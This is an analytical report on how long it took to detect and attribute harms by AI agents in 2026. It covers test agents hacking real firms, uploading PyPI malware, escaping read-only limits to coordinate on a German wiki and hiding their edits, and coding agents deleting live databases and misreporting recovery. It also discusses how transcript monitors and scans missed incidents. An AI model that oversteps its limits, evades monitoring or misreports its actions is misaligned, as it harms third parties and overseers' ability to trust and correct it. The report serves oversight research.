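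In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It attacked the company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the third, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

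Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and might still be unaware if Anthropic had not looked.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic's Claude breached 3 orgs, uploaded PyPI malware during tests* (2026) puts the delay at around three months, and a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Representative Casar, gives a similar figure. A fourth incident, in January, went undetected for longer, six to eight months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic discovered this in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, when it found a set from runs with internet access that its first search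 had missed.

Nearly all of this time passed between the start of the harm and its detection. In a longer report of 9 September, Anthropic says each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the harm began within hours, or at most a day or two, of the run's start.

These long delays are only weak evidence that the incidents were hard to spot. Anthropic looked when it did because of news from another company, so the delay in each case is mostly the time between the run and 23 July. An identical run on 20 July would have had a delay of four days, even with the same monitoring. Once people looked, three of the four incidents took a day to find.

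### A package removed within the hour

The malicious package is the only Anthropic incident in which an outsider noticed something long before the developer did. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it and ran its hidden code. One, which belonged to a security company, leaked credentials that the agent then used to get into the company's live database.

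PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. In July Anthropic wrote that the package was available for "roughly one hour", a figure BleepingComputer repeats. In September Anthropic wrote that PyPI removed it "within an hour". The September account followed a closer study of the transcript, so "at most an hour" is the better estimate, but neither account is precise enough to give a figure in minutes.

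The removal counts as detection rather than just an alert because the system responsible for responding classified the package as malicious and acted. PyPI's detection delay was therefore under an hour, but nobody traced the package to Claude until Anthropic's review.

It is unclear how long that took, because Anthropic did not disclose the date of the run. The run must have taken place between April, when the earliest of the first three incidents occurred, and 23 July, when the review began, so the attribution delay was between about a day and 16 weeks. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, uses the date of Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July, as a fallback for the incident date. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but the date can't be used to calculate delays, because Anthropic had detected the incident six days earlier.

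Removing the package quickly did little to help the security company, because PyPI could not take back the stolen credentials. The agent was preparing a second malicious package when its session timed out.

The agent reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th, out of 1,881. If its actions were spread evenly over a run of 10 to 34 hours, it spent between 7 and 25 hours on the open internet before anyone outside was harmed. This crude estimate suggests that somebody reading the transcript live would have had hours to step in.

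Anthropic later revised its account of who was affected, and now believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. StepSecurity, which analyses malicious packages every day, is a similar firm, and people asked whether it was the unnamed victim. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic Incident* that the firm did not want to assume it was unaffected just because it had not been notified, so it asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not the victim.

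### Irregular's other customers, and OpenAI's wider review

Irregular also ran tests for other developers. In early August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test with the same kind of misconfiguration. The website's address matched the fictional target's name.

Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), the model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an undisclosed organisation's systems. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Meta said it would publish more once it had established the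 facts. Meta knew of the intrusion by 5 August, but these accounts don't give the date it happened or the date Meta learned of it, so none of the delays can be calculated.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test, and each time stopped after determining that the company was real. Google knew by July but confirmed the intrusions only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. According to Willison's summary of the Journal's report, Google thought that the intrusions did not warrant public disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped. If unauthorised access counts as harm, Google took one to three months to detect it, and the public found out seven to eleven weeks after that. Anthropic published its incidents within a week of finding them, including one in which the model had also stopped by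 itself.

The cases at these four developers involved the same testing company and, according to Irregular and the developers, much the same fault, so they are not independent evidence about detection. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, which may be how some of the other developers learned of their own cases.

By the end of July, OpenAI's review of its own systems had found more cases of agents breaching their containment, according to a Reuters report carried by CTech. One source described the cases as limited and said that none of these agents were believed to have left OpenAI's network.

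On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to twelve more websites. By then OpenAI had published details only of the Hugging Face attack, though it had acknowledged that agents had also targeted other sites, less seriously. The researchers found, among other things, that agents had put one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI's review had missed this activity or had found it and not yet published it. If the review had missed it, the detection delay was still running in September. Otherwise, the delay was in reporting.

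These developers and AISI have since moved towards catching such activity live. OpenAI's strategy chief said in October that staff could now stop training immediately if models used the internet in unauthorised ways. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had lacked others, including monitoring that can intervene in real time. AISI is building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

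### Where the attribution delay goes

Hugging Face knew for about a week that it had been attacked before anyone could say whose agents were responsible. Anthropic's reviewers had no attribution delay because they were reading stored transcripts, each of which belonged to a known run of a known model. A reviewer who recognises an intrusion in a transcript already knows whose agent did it and can usually see which step did the damage. The entire delay is therefore the time taken to detect the intrusion.

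| Incident | When the agent acted | When the developer or tester recognised it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 10 runs | from 25 July | 28 July | 2¼ to 3½ days |
| Google, three companies | May | July | 1 to 3 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic, malicious package | April to 23 July | 24 July | 1 day to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

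In every row, the developer or tester traced the harm to the agent immediately or within minutes, but only because they owned both the agent and the records. An average of these delays would make tracing look easier than it is for anyone without that access. In the package incident, PyPI detected the malware in under an hour but could not have identified the agent. Listing Anthropic as the only observer would leave out PyPI's attribution delay, the only one in the set that resembles Hugging Face's.

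A table by the law firm Lowenstein compares how long identification took in three of the disclosures: days for OpenAI, months for Anthropic and less than four days for AISI. These figures measure two different things, because Anthropic's and AISI's run until the agent was identified, while OpenAI's ends with the agent still unidentified.

Once Anthropic had detected the harm, tracing it to a run took no time, but a considered account of why it happened took almost seven weeks and remains incomplete. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By 9 September it thought instead that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that favoured carrying on. It said that it should not have relied so heavily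 on what Claude said it believed. It still had not found a single root cause in training.

### What a clean search can show

After finding the January incident, Anthropic ran a much wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

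This is much better evidence than the earlier search, in which Anthropic relied on AI agents to gather the relevant transcripts and the agents overlooked a set. Searching nearly everything removes most of that risk. The result still depends on the first stage, since the second did not cover the other 98%. A filter for internet access would also do little to reveal harm inside a developer's own network, like the July break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

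The second stage has a different weakness, which is that Claude was judging transcripts of Claude. In Anthropic's later replay tests, the reasoning in the package transcript led one type of AI monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A scan that detects each incident with probability *r* detects all four with probability *r*⁴. One that misses a quarter of such incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time, and one that misses half would do so about 6% of the time. A scan that misses a quarter leaves, on average, one incident undiscovered for every three it finds. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, so they were an easier test than new incidents would be.

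Within a month of this result, on 9 October, Anthropic published a blog post about further activity by its agents, without naming the websites they had targeted. According to a New York Times passage quoted by Willison, two people with knowledge of the incidents said that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. Agents also sent a fake homicide tip to Philadelphia's police, according to the Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) attributes the applications to practice environments that failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one application dates from May and 19 from August, and that the government had processed none of them when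 they came to light.

All of this is consistent with the September result. An incomplete visa form is less serious than a break-in, so the scan could have covered the May application and still reported "no other cases of similar or worse severity". It could also have missed the application or not included that test. The result did not mean that nothing else had happened. The nineteen August applications are more troubling in one respect, because agents submitted them after Anthropic had begun searching for this kind of contact with the outside world. The search and the first fixes had concentrated on hacking tests.

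A search can also find only records that somebody has kept. Anthropic discovered a January incident in August because it still had the transcript. Under the 30-day default for customers' data in 2025, the transcript would have been deleted by early March. Lowenstein advises companies to pick one important agent task and check which of its records would still exist 90 days later. If Anthropic had kept records for only 90 days, it would have lost the record of the January incident, and perhaps of the April one too. The scans mainly covered Anthropic's own testing and training, so they provide little evidence about what customers' agents did over the same months.

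The altered tool outputs that Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI show that transcripts can also mislead a reader. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in these four incidents. At AISI, however, an agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless after someone challenged its code. AISI still had its own record of the run, but for the agent's reasoning it had only summaries supplied by the models' developers. It cautions that these may be less faithful than the original reasoning.

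An outside check would help with several of these doubts. Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed by 9 September, gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the periods in which the four incidents occurred. Without those additional transcripts, reviewers could judge Anthropic's explanations of the four incidents but not whether its scans had missed others. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended.

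## Agent activity that outsiders found on public websites

Outsiders have only the traces that agents leave on other people's websites, so they may not know whose agents they have found, as developers do when they search their own transcripts. The best documented traces are on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that Helmut Leitner hosts from Graz, Austria. The wiki was 25 years old and almost abandoned when agents began using it to pass messages to one another in May 2026. A moderator noticed within nine days, but the public did not learn whose agents they were for more than three months.

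### Six weeks on DseWiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report that Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on 4 September, reconstructs the episode from the wiki's edit history. The agents were working on timed research tasks, such as looking up wage statistics. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way around the restriction. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, explains why they bothered. The later questions in each task allowed as little as 13 seconds for an answer, and later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones. An answer posted on the wiki therefore became a crib sheet for whoever came next.

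The earliest trace the researchers found is an attempt to edit a different public wiki on 11 May. The first successful edit to DseWiki came on 24 May, when agents began posting lists of useful links. A moderator noticed these and cleaned them up on 2 June, according to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening. At the peak, Cornelißen reports, he deleted about 100 a day while agents added about 400. Some agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

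Published counts of the agents' edits differ in what they cover. The researchers found about 18,000 posts across six wikis. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone, of which 13,403 are in the public dataset. The agents created roughly 4,600 pages, while people had written 2,640 on DseWiki since 2001.

The German wiki's moderator had been fighting the agents' activity since the beginning of June. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, but that is when the researchers found it. Detection requires only that someone recognise that something unauthorised is happening, and the moderator had done so. If the harm began with the first edit, it was detected after nine days, but tracing it to the agents took months.

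It is unclear what the moderator thought he was deleting. Willison calls the early posts spam, and a volunteer who found lists of links on a dormant wiki would probably assume the same. The first dated sign that anyone at the site blamed AI agents is a notice posted on the morning of 4 September, in which Leitner gave months of agent activity as the reason for ending open editing.

About half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", so a visitor in June could have made a good guess at the operator from the list of account names. But hardly anyone was visiting the site, and those who did had little reason to take the names literally. At Hugging Face, by contrast, investigators needed evidence from two companies to identify the operator.

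The Hugging Face attack prompted the researchers to start looking for stray agents. They asked Kimi K3, a model from a different developer, where agents might leave messages, and checked its suggestions. They published within about two weeks of finding the posts. The date of discovery mostly reflects when somebody decided to look, as with Anthropic's review of its own transcripts.

### When OpenAI knew

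The wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited on 21 June, a day before the agents stopped, and 33 such addresses visited on 26 June. The researchers conclude from these visits that OpenAI had already discovered the messages and probably shut the agents down.

This is a reasonable inference, though a run might also have ended on schedule that day. Agents had also been reaching other sites through urlquery.net, a security service that opens web links and publishes reports on them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this traffic collapsed on the same day as the wiki edits. The moderator's deletions could not have caused that, so the cause was probably on the operator's side, although it could still have been a scheduled finish. The visits of 26 June are stronger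 evidence, because it is hard to explain why 33 addresses linked to OpenAI would visit a dormant German wiki on one day unless people there were sharing the link.

Reuters reported on 4 September, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four sources told Reuters that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

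Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, and did not say in its statement what it had known or when. The company described the incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI also objected to the word "hacking".

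The visitor logs and the Reuters report may both be right. If an engineer opened the wiki in June, someone at OpenAI knew about it then, but the officials in the Reuters story may have heard much later. OpenAI has had this kind of delay with a message board on its own package server, which another team had seen in May but its security leaders were still unaware of in early July.

The case therefore needs two attribution dates, one for when somebody traces the activity to an agent without disclosing it (private attribution) and one for when the people affected and everyone else can learn of it (public attribution).

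| Party | Learned of the activity | Tied it to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 2 June | unknown |
| OpenAI staff | probably 21 June | probably at once |
| Researchers | late August | by 4 September |
| Public | 4 September | 4 September |

Private attribution probably came 19 days after the moderator's discovery, and public attribution came 94 days after it. The 75 days in between were a reporting delay, because nobody needed that time to work out whose agents they were. If the delay is counted only from when the officials in the Reuters story found out, it was shorter and lasted an unknown number of weeks.

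The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. It is therefore unclear whether the regulator received the report before or after newspapers made the incident public.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls OpenAI's silence a cover-up. He points out that the company omitted the wiki from both its technical report of 26 August and its reply to members of Congress on 31 August, although one of their questions rather clearly covered such cases. Whether the omissions were deliberate depends on who inside OpenAI knew, which can't be determined from the visitor logs. The omission from the reply to Congress is harder to excuse, because a direct question gave the company a reason to ask its own staff.

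Disclosing the wiki incident in June would more plausibly have helped Hugging Face trace the attack to OpenAI sooner than prevented it, because Hugging Face's analysts would have had an obvious company to ask. Von Arx doubts that the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the incident, but that seems too strong. On 27 June, the day after the 33 visits, OpenAI's responders traced an alert about unusual network activity to its evaluations and let the run continue. Noticing odd behaviour therefore did not by itself lead the company to stop the run, though public pressure might have.

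### Whether unwanted edits count as harm

There are no reports that anyone lost money or private data on DseWiki. People had edited it only about 20 times in the previous decade, so there was almost no community to disrupt. But a volunteer spent his evenings quickly deleting pages and still fell behind. Agents also replaced the home page with lists of links nine times, and someone had to restore it each time.

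OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the edits as harm to property and disruption of a virtual community. It wrongly dates them to spring 2024, which would add two years to any delay calculated from that date. The two harms may have begun on different days. In the table below, the time to detection runs from the first successful edit on 24 May to the moderator's discovery on 2 June.

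| What counts as harm | Harm onset | Action-to-harm delay | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised edit | 24 May | 0 days | 9 days |
| Somebody having to clean up | 2 June | 9 days | 0 days |
| More edits than the moderator could remove | about 16 June | about 23 days | about −14 days |
| The end of open editing | 4 September | 103 days | −94 days |

In every row, public attribution comes 94 days after detection and the total is 103 days. The definition of harm affects only how the first nine days appear. Depending on the definition, the moderator can look slightly late or very early, even though what he did and when he did it are the same in every row.

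Counting any unauthorised edit as harm is the most practical choice because the edit history shows exactly when the edit was made. The point at which a nuisance becomes a disruption is harder to date, since it depends on how much spare time the moderator had. But under this definition a stray link marks the start of harm just as a stolen database would, so analysts also need to record how serious the harm was. An analyst who thinks that no edit to a dormant wiki is harmful should record a hazard instead and keep only the nine-day interval from action to detection.

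Counting from the failed attempt of 11 May would add 13 days to the delay from action to harm in each row, but that attempt was on another site, and nothing published shows that the same agents were involved.

Other sites suffered more tangible effects. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool it hosts and loaded its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that Wikimedia found the activity itself and that the attack on the tool was not a successful hack. The server load costs money whether or not the edits count as harm. Wikimedia also made the attribution itself, which Leitner's volunteers did not have the staff to attempt.

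### How investigators linked other sites to OpenAI

After the DseWiki report was published, volunteers began searching for agent activity on other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by 10 September, members of a chat group called Swarmchasers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Investigators who spoke to Reuters gave different counts, all above ten. Most finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but in most cases could not tell which company ran them. OpenAI had acknowledged only DseWiki.

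These attributions rest on several kinds of evidence, and some of it is much better than the rest.

An agent's own statement of who runs it is weak evidence, because anyone can type any name into an open wiki. The agents on DseWiki even impersonated its moderators. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents used 3,700 different names there. That number makes a prankster posting by hand slightly less likely, but it doesn't rule out a prankster using agents.

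Network addresses provide an independent check on who ran the agents. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies. If a quarter of the other operators who might have run these agents also use Azure, the addresses would multiply the odds that OpenAI ran them by at most four (1 ÷ 0.25). The number of edits adds almost nothing, since they presumably share an operator and therefore count as one observation.

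Matching text is the best way to link one site with another. Investigators looked for identical strings of data posted on DseWiki and elsewhere at around the same time, for similar usernames, and for the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Two unrelated groups of agents are unlikely to post the same odd string in the same week. A shared question shows that agents had the same task, but not necessarily the same operator, because several developers may get their tests from the same supplier, as Irregular's customers did. The DseWiki data was also easy to download and copy after 4 September, so a matching post dated June is stronger evidence than one dated October.

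Timing mainly strengthens other evidence. Cable and colleagues connected the urlquery.net traffic with the wiki through timing, shared targets and shared tactics. They found attempts to hack three data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. They linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to the DseWiki agents, but not the New Mexico one. None appears to have succeeded.

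Only a company's confirmation can settle who operated the agents, because the company has the transcripts. Confirmation also strengthens every match with the confirmed site. A matching string on a second wiki showed only that it had the same visitors as DseWiki until OpenAI accepted that the DseWiki agents were its own, after which the match pointed to OpenAI. But a confirmation covers only what the company chooses to confirm. Outsiders know who the operator was, but they still don't know which runs produced the posts, or even whether the agents were being trained or tested.

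The urlquery.net records also put the start of the activity earlier. Cable and colleagues date the first clear case to 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one workaround after another. There are weaker signs from November 2025. The findings were published on 23 September, 201 days after the 6 March case, which is the longest interval in any of the cases found by outsiders. This interval does not count as a delay in detecting harm, because fetching public statistics by an unusual route does no obvious harm. Similar traffic continued until at least 16 September, twelve days after the DseWiki story broke.

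### Records that outsiders cannot recover

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours in late September following the same trail using only public data. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's initial findings covered 55 websites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic's site. This is not a count of victims, because most of the data that agents collected was public and the harm to many of the sites may amount to some unwanted traffic.

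The company's fuller report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), describes activity between March and September. Agents had reached unreleased test versions of some sites, including the Australian health institute's. As far as the investigators know, the data the agents got there was also public. The investigators also found agents looking for exposed configuration files, but no sign that the agents obtained any. However, some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data.

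Agents tried to open accounts with email, browser and link-scanning services. Work done from a private account does not appear in a public search, but the service could look it up if it kept the record and somebody asked. An erased record can be recovered only if another party has a copy, and here that party is most likely OpenAI. Outsiders may therefore never learn the full extent of any harm, even though OpenAI could determine it for as long as it keeps its transcripts. If the transcripts are also erased, nobody will be able to determine when the harm began or whether there was any.

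On 23 September, Cable and colleagues reported no evidence of a successful attack in the public records. The same day, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that an agent had gained access to non-public government information. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues had warned that their records were incomplete and that a successful attempt might have left no public trace. An analyst relying only on those records would have entered "no harm known" for a case in which the affected government knew of harm.

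Missing records also affect which incidents outsiders find. DseWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, even after a moderator deletes the page, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages in late August. A few short pages are lost. If the wiki had kept deleted pages for only 30 days, everything the moderator removed by 22 June would have disappeared by 22 July, a month before anyone looked for it. Searches like this one will mostly find agents that happened to use sites that keep records for a long time.

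## Reports from ordinary use: deleted data, faulty code and attacks run through agents

Most of the cases so far came from developers' own tests and training, and outsiders had to work out whose agents they had found. When a business owner's coding agent deletes a database, the person running the agent is also the one harmed, and the first account is usually an angry post on social media. These posts can be precise about when the loss happened but are less reliable about how much the owner lost.

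### Nine seconds, ten minutes and three days

PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held the live database. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

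The deletion was itself the harm, so the action-to-harm delay was nine seconds at most. Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the detection delay was shorter than that. The attribution delay was probably close to zero, because the chief executive's reply, "We have evals for this" (tests of how AI systems behave), suggests that Crane's first message already blamed an agent. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives only the date of the incident, which is too coarse to measure any of these delays.

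Crane noticed the loss within minutes but needed about three days to learn its extent. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. According to Tom's Hardware, he posted on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster.

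The temporary loss still did damage. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. If the harm is dated from when customers were first affected, it began the morning after the deletion, most of a day after Crane noticed the loss.

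Noticing the deletion early did not help, because he had no way to reverse it. Railway already let customers undo deletions made through its dashboard for 48 hours, but not those made through the programming interface, which the agent used. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the programming interface. If it had done so before April, noticing the deletion within ten minutes would probably have been enough to prevent Saturday's trouble.

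Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied with a list of the safety rules it had broken. Such confessions are weak evidence, although press coverage makes them look like a finished investigation. A model asked to explain itself afterwards may produce a plausible story, and Anthropic later regretted relying on Claude's own statements about what it had believed. The deletion command is better evidence of which step caused the damage, but it doesn't show why the agent ran it.

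### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business company SaaStr, during his 12-day experiment with the agent. His posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, say that the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He then tried the rollback and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

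Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data, and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Lemkin already knew which agent was responsible because he had been using it himself, but Replit's confirmation two days later made the attribution more certain.

The Stack dismissed the incident as overblown and faulted Lemkin for believing the agent when it said a rollback was impossible. That is partly fair, since the data was recovered. But the agent's wrong answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believed it may start rebuilding from scratch or overwrite the copy needed to restore the data.

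Incident records can preserve this mistaken first estimate. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry, describes "permanent data loss" even though it is dated 19 July, a day after Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. An estimate of the size of a loss therefore needs its own date, as detection does. The estimate fell as people learned more about the PocketOS and Replit incidents, but rose at DseWiki and OpenAI because investigators kept finding more sites.

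### A television series that an agent apparently did not delete

On Wednesday 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to start on 22 November. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the story that morning under a headline that blamed an agent. The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. The next day *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim in English and made clear that the sources were unnamed.

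TV4 investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that a backup had failed. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the investigation found no AI involvement, and that the raw footage survived. TV4 had to postpone the premiere to 2027 to edit the series again.

TV4's explanation is more credible. A named executive vouches for it, and human error and a failed backup are unflattering for a broadcaster to announce. Some doubt remains because the company that investigated had an interest in the outcome, but there is no comparable evidence that the agent was responsible.

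The correction was quick but had little effect. Less than 40 hours after Örn's article, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gave TV4's explanation in its subheading, while its text still said that an agent had deleted the season. Prada introduced the story as a repeat of the PocketOS deletion, which he said had wiped out a whole company by deleting its code. The agent in that incident had actually deleted data, which Railway recovered in April. A famous incident probably makes the next accusation easier to believe.

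An analyst working from the first day's coverage would have attributed the harm to "some AI agent" and perhaps recorded a short attribution delay. After the correction, the case has no agent action from which to measure delays, so none should be recorded. Keeping such a case and marking the attribution as withdrawn is better than deleting it, because the rate of wrong attributions is useful to know. A short attribution delay can result from either good records or a guess.

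### Faulty code and the age of a defect

A bug that an agent writes into a program may cause no visible damage for months. Programmers record each set of changes as a commit, usually group commits into a pull request, and merge the request into the project once they accept it. The project's history records the date of every change, so researchers can follow a line of agent-written code from the merge until somebody alters it.

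*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. It identified agent work using a dataset that labels pull requests by their branch names, bot accounts and co-author notes. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines in 182 projects for 13 months and matched the names, email addresses and signatures on commits against those of known agents. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used similar marks to collect about 302,600 commits by AI coding tools, and ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit.

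| Study | What it timed or counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line after merging | Median of 40 days among lines that somebody changed |
| Xia and Miller | Changes to a line, sorted by purpose | Agent lines changed about as often as human lines, but 46% more often to correct something |
| Liu and colleagues | Problems flagged by automatic checkers | 22.7% of tracked problems still present in the latest version |

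The 40 days describe only the lines, written by agents or people, that somebody changed before the end of 2025. By then, programmers had changed 28% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines, with every pull request given equal weight. Rahman and colleagues observed every line for at least five months, so the median life of all lines must be longer than that. Similarly, an average delay calculated from discovered incidents leaves out the incidents that nobody has discovered yet.

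Programmers change code to add features or keep up with changes elsewhere, as well as to fix faults, so Rahman and colleagues treat a change as neutral. They classed 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code as corrections, compared with 32.5% for human code.

Xia and Miller come closer to measuring harm, since they separate corrections from other changes. But a 46% higher rate of correction has two possible explanations. As a rough approximation,

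rate of correction = share of lines with a defect × speed at which people find and fix defects

If agents write 46% more defects and people fix them at the usual speed, the rate rises by 46%. It rises by the same amount if agents write no more defects than people but maintainers find them 46% faster, perhaps because they distrust agent code and check it more closely. Only in the second case would detection delays be shorter. Xia and Miller also found that agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses at the time of merging, which at least partly favours the first explanation.

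The 46% figure may depend on how researchers classify the commits. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the group behind the January study reran five published designs on its own data and found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections changed with the classification method. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed almost perfectly with the labels one of them had assigned by hand to 100 commits, which is reassuring about their data, but the sample is small for so large a claim. The same paper describes work by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who found that the odds of a verified fix to the same file within 30 days were 62% higher for agents' pull requests. This supports the view that agent code needs more repair, though only for defects that people catch within a month.

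*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), by contrast, found that programmers reverted (undid) Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits. The paper also looked at files in which a human later fixed a bug. Claude Code had made the commit immediately before the fix only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict.

This second test works poorly for defects that take a long time to notice. If an agent introduces a bug in March, a person edits the same file in April, and somebody fixes the bug in May, the test points to the April edit. The longer a defect stays hidden, the more likely someone is to have edited the file since. The result therefore applies mainly to bugs that people noticed quickly.

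### When the harm from a bug begins

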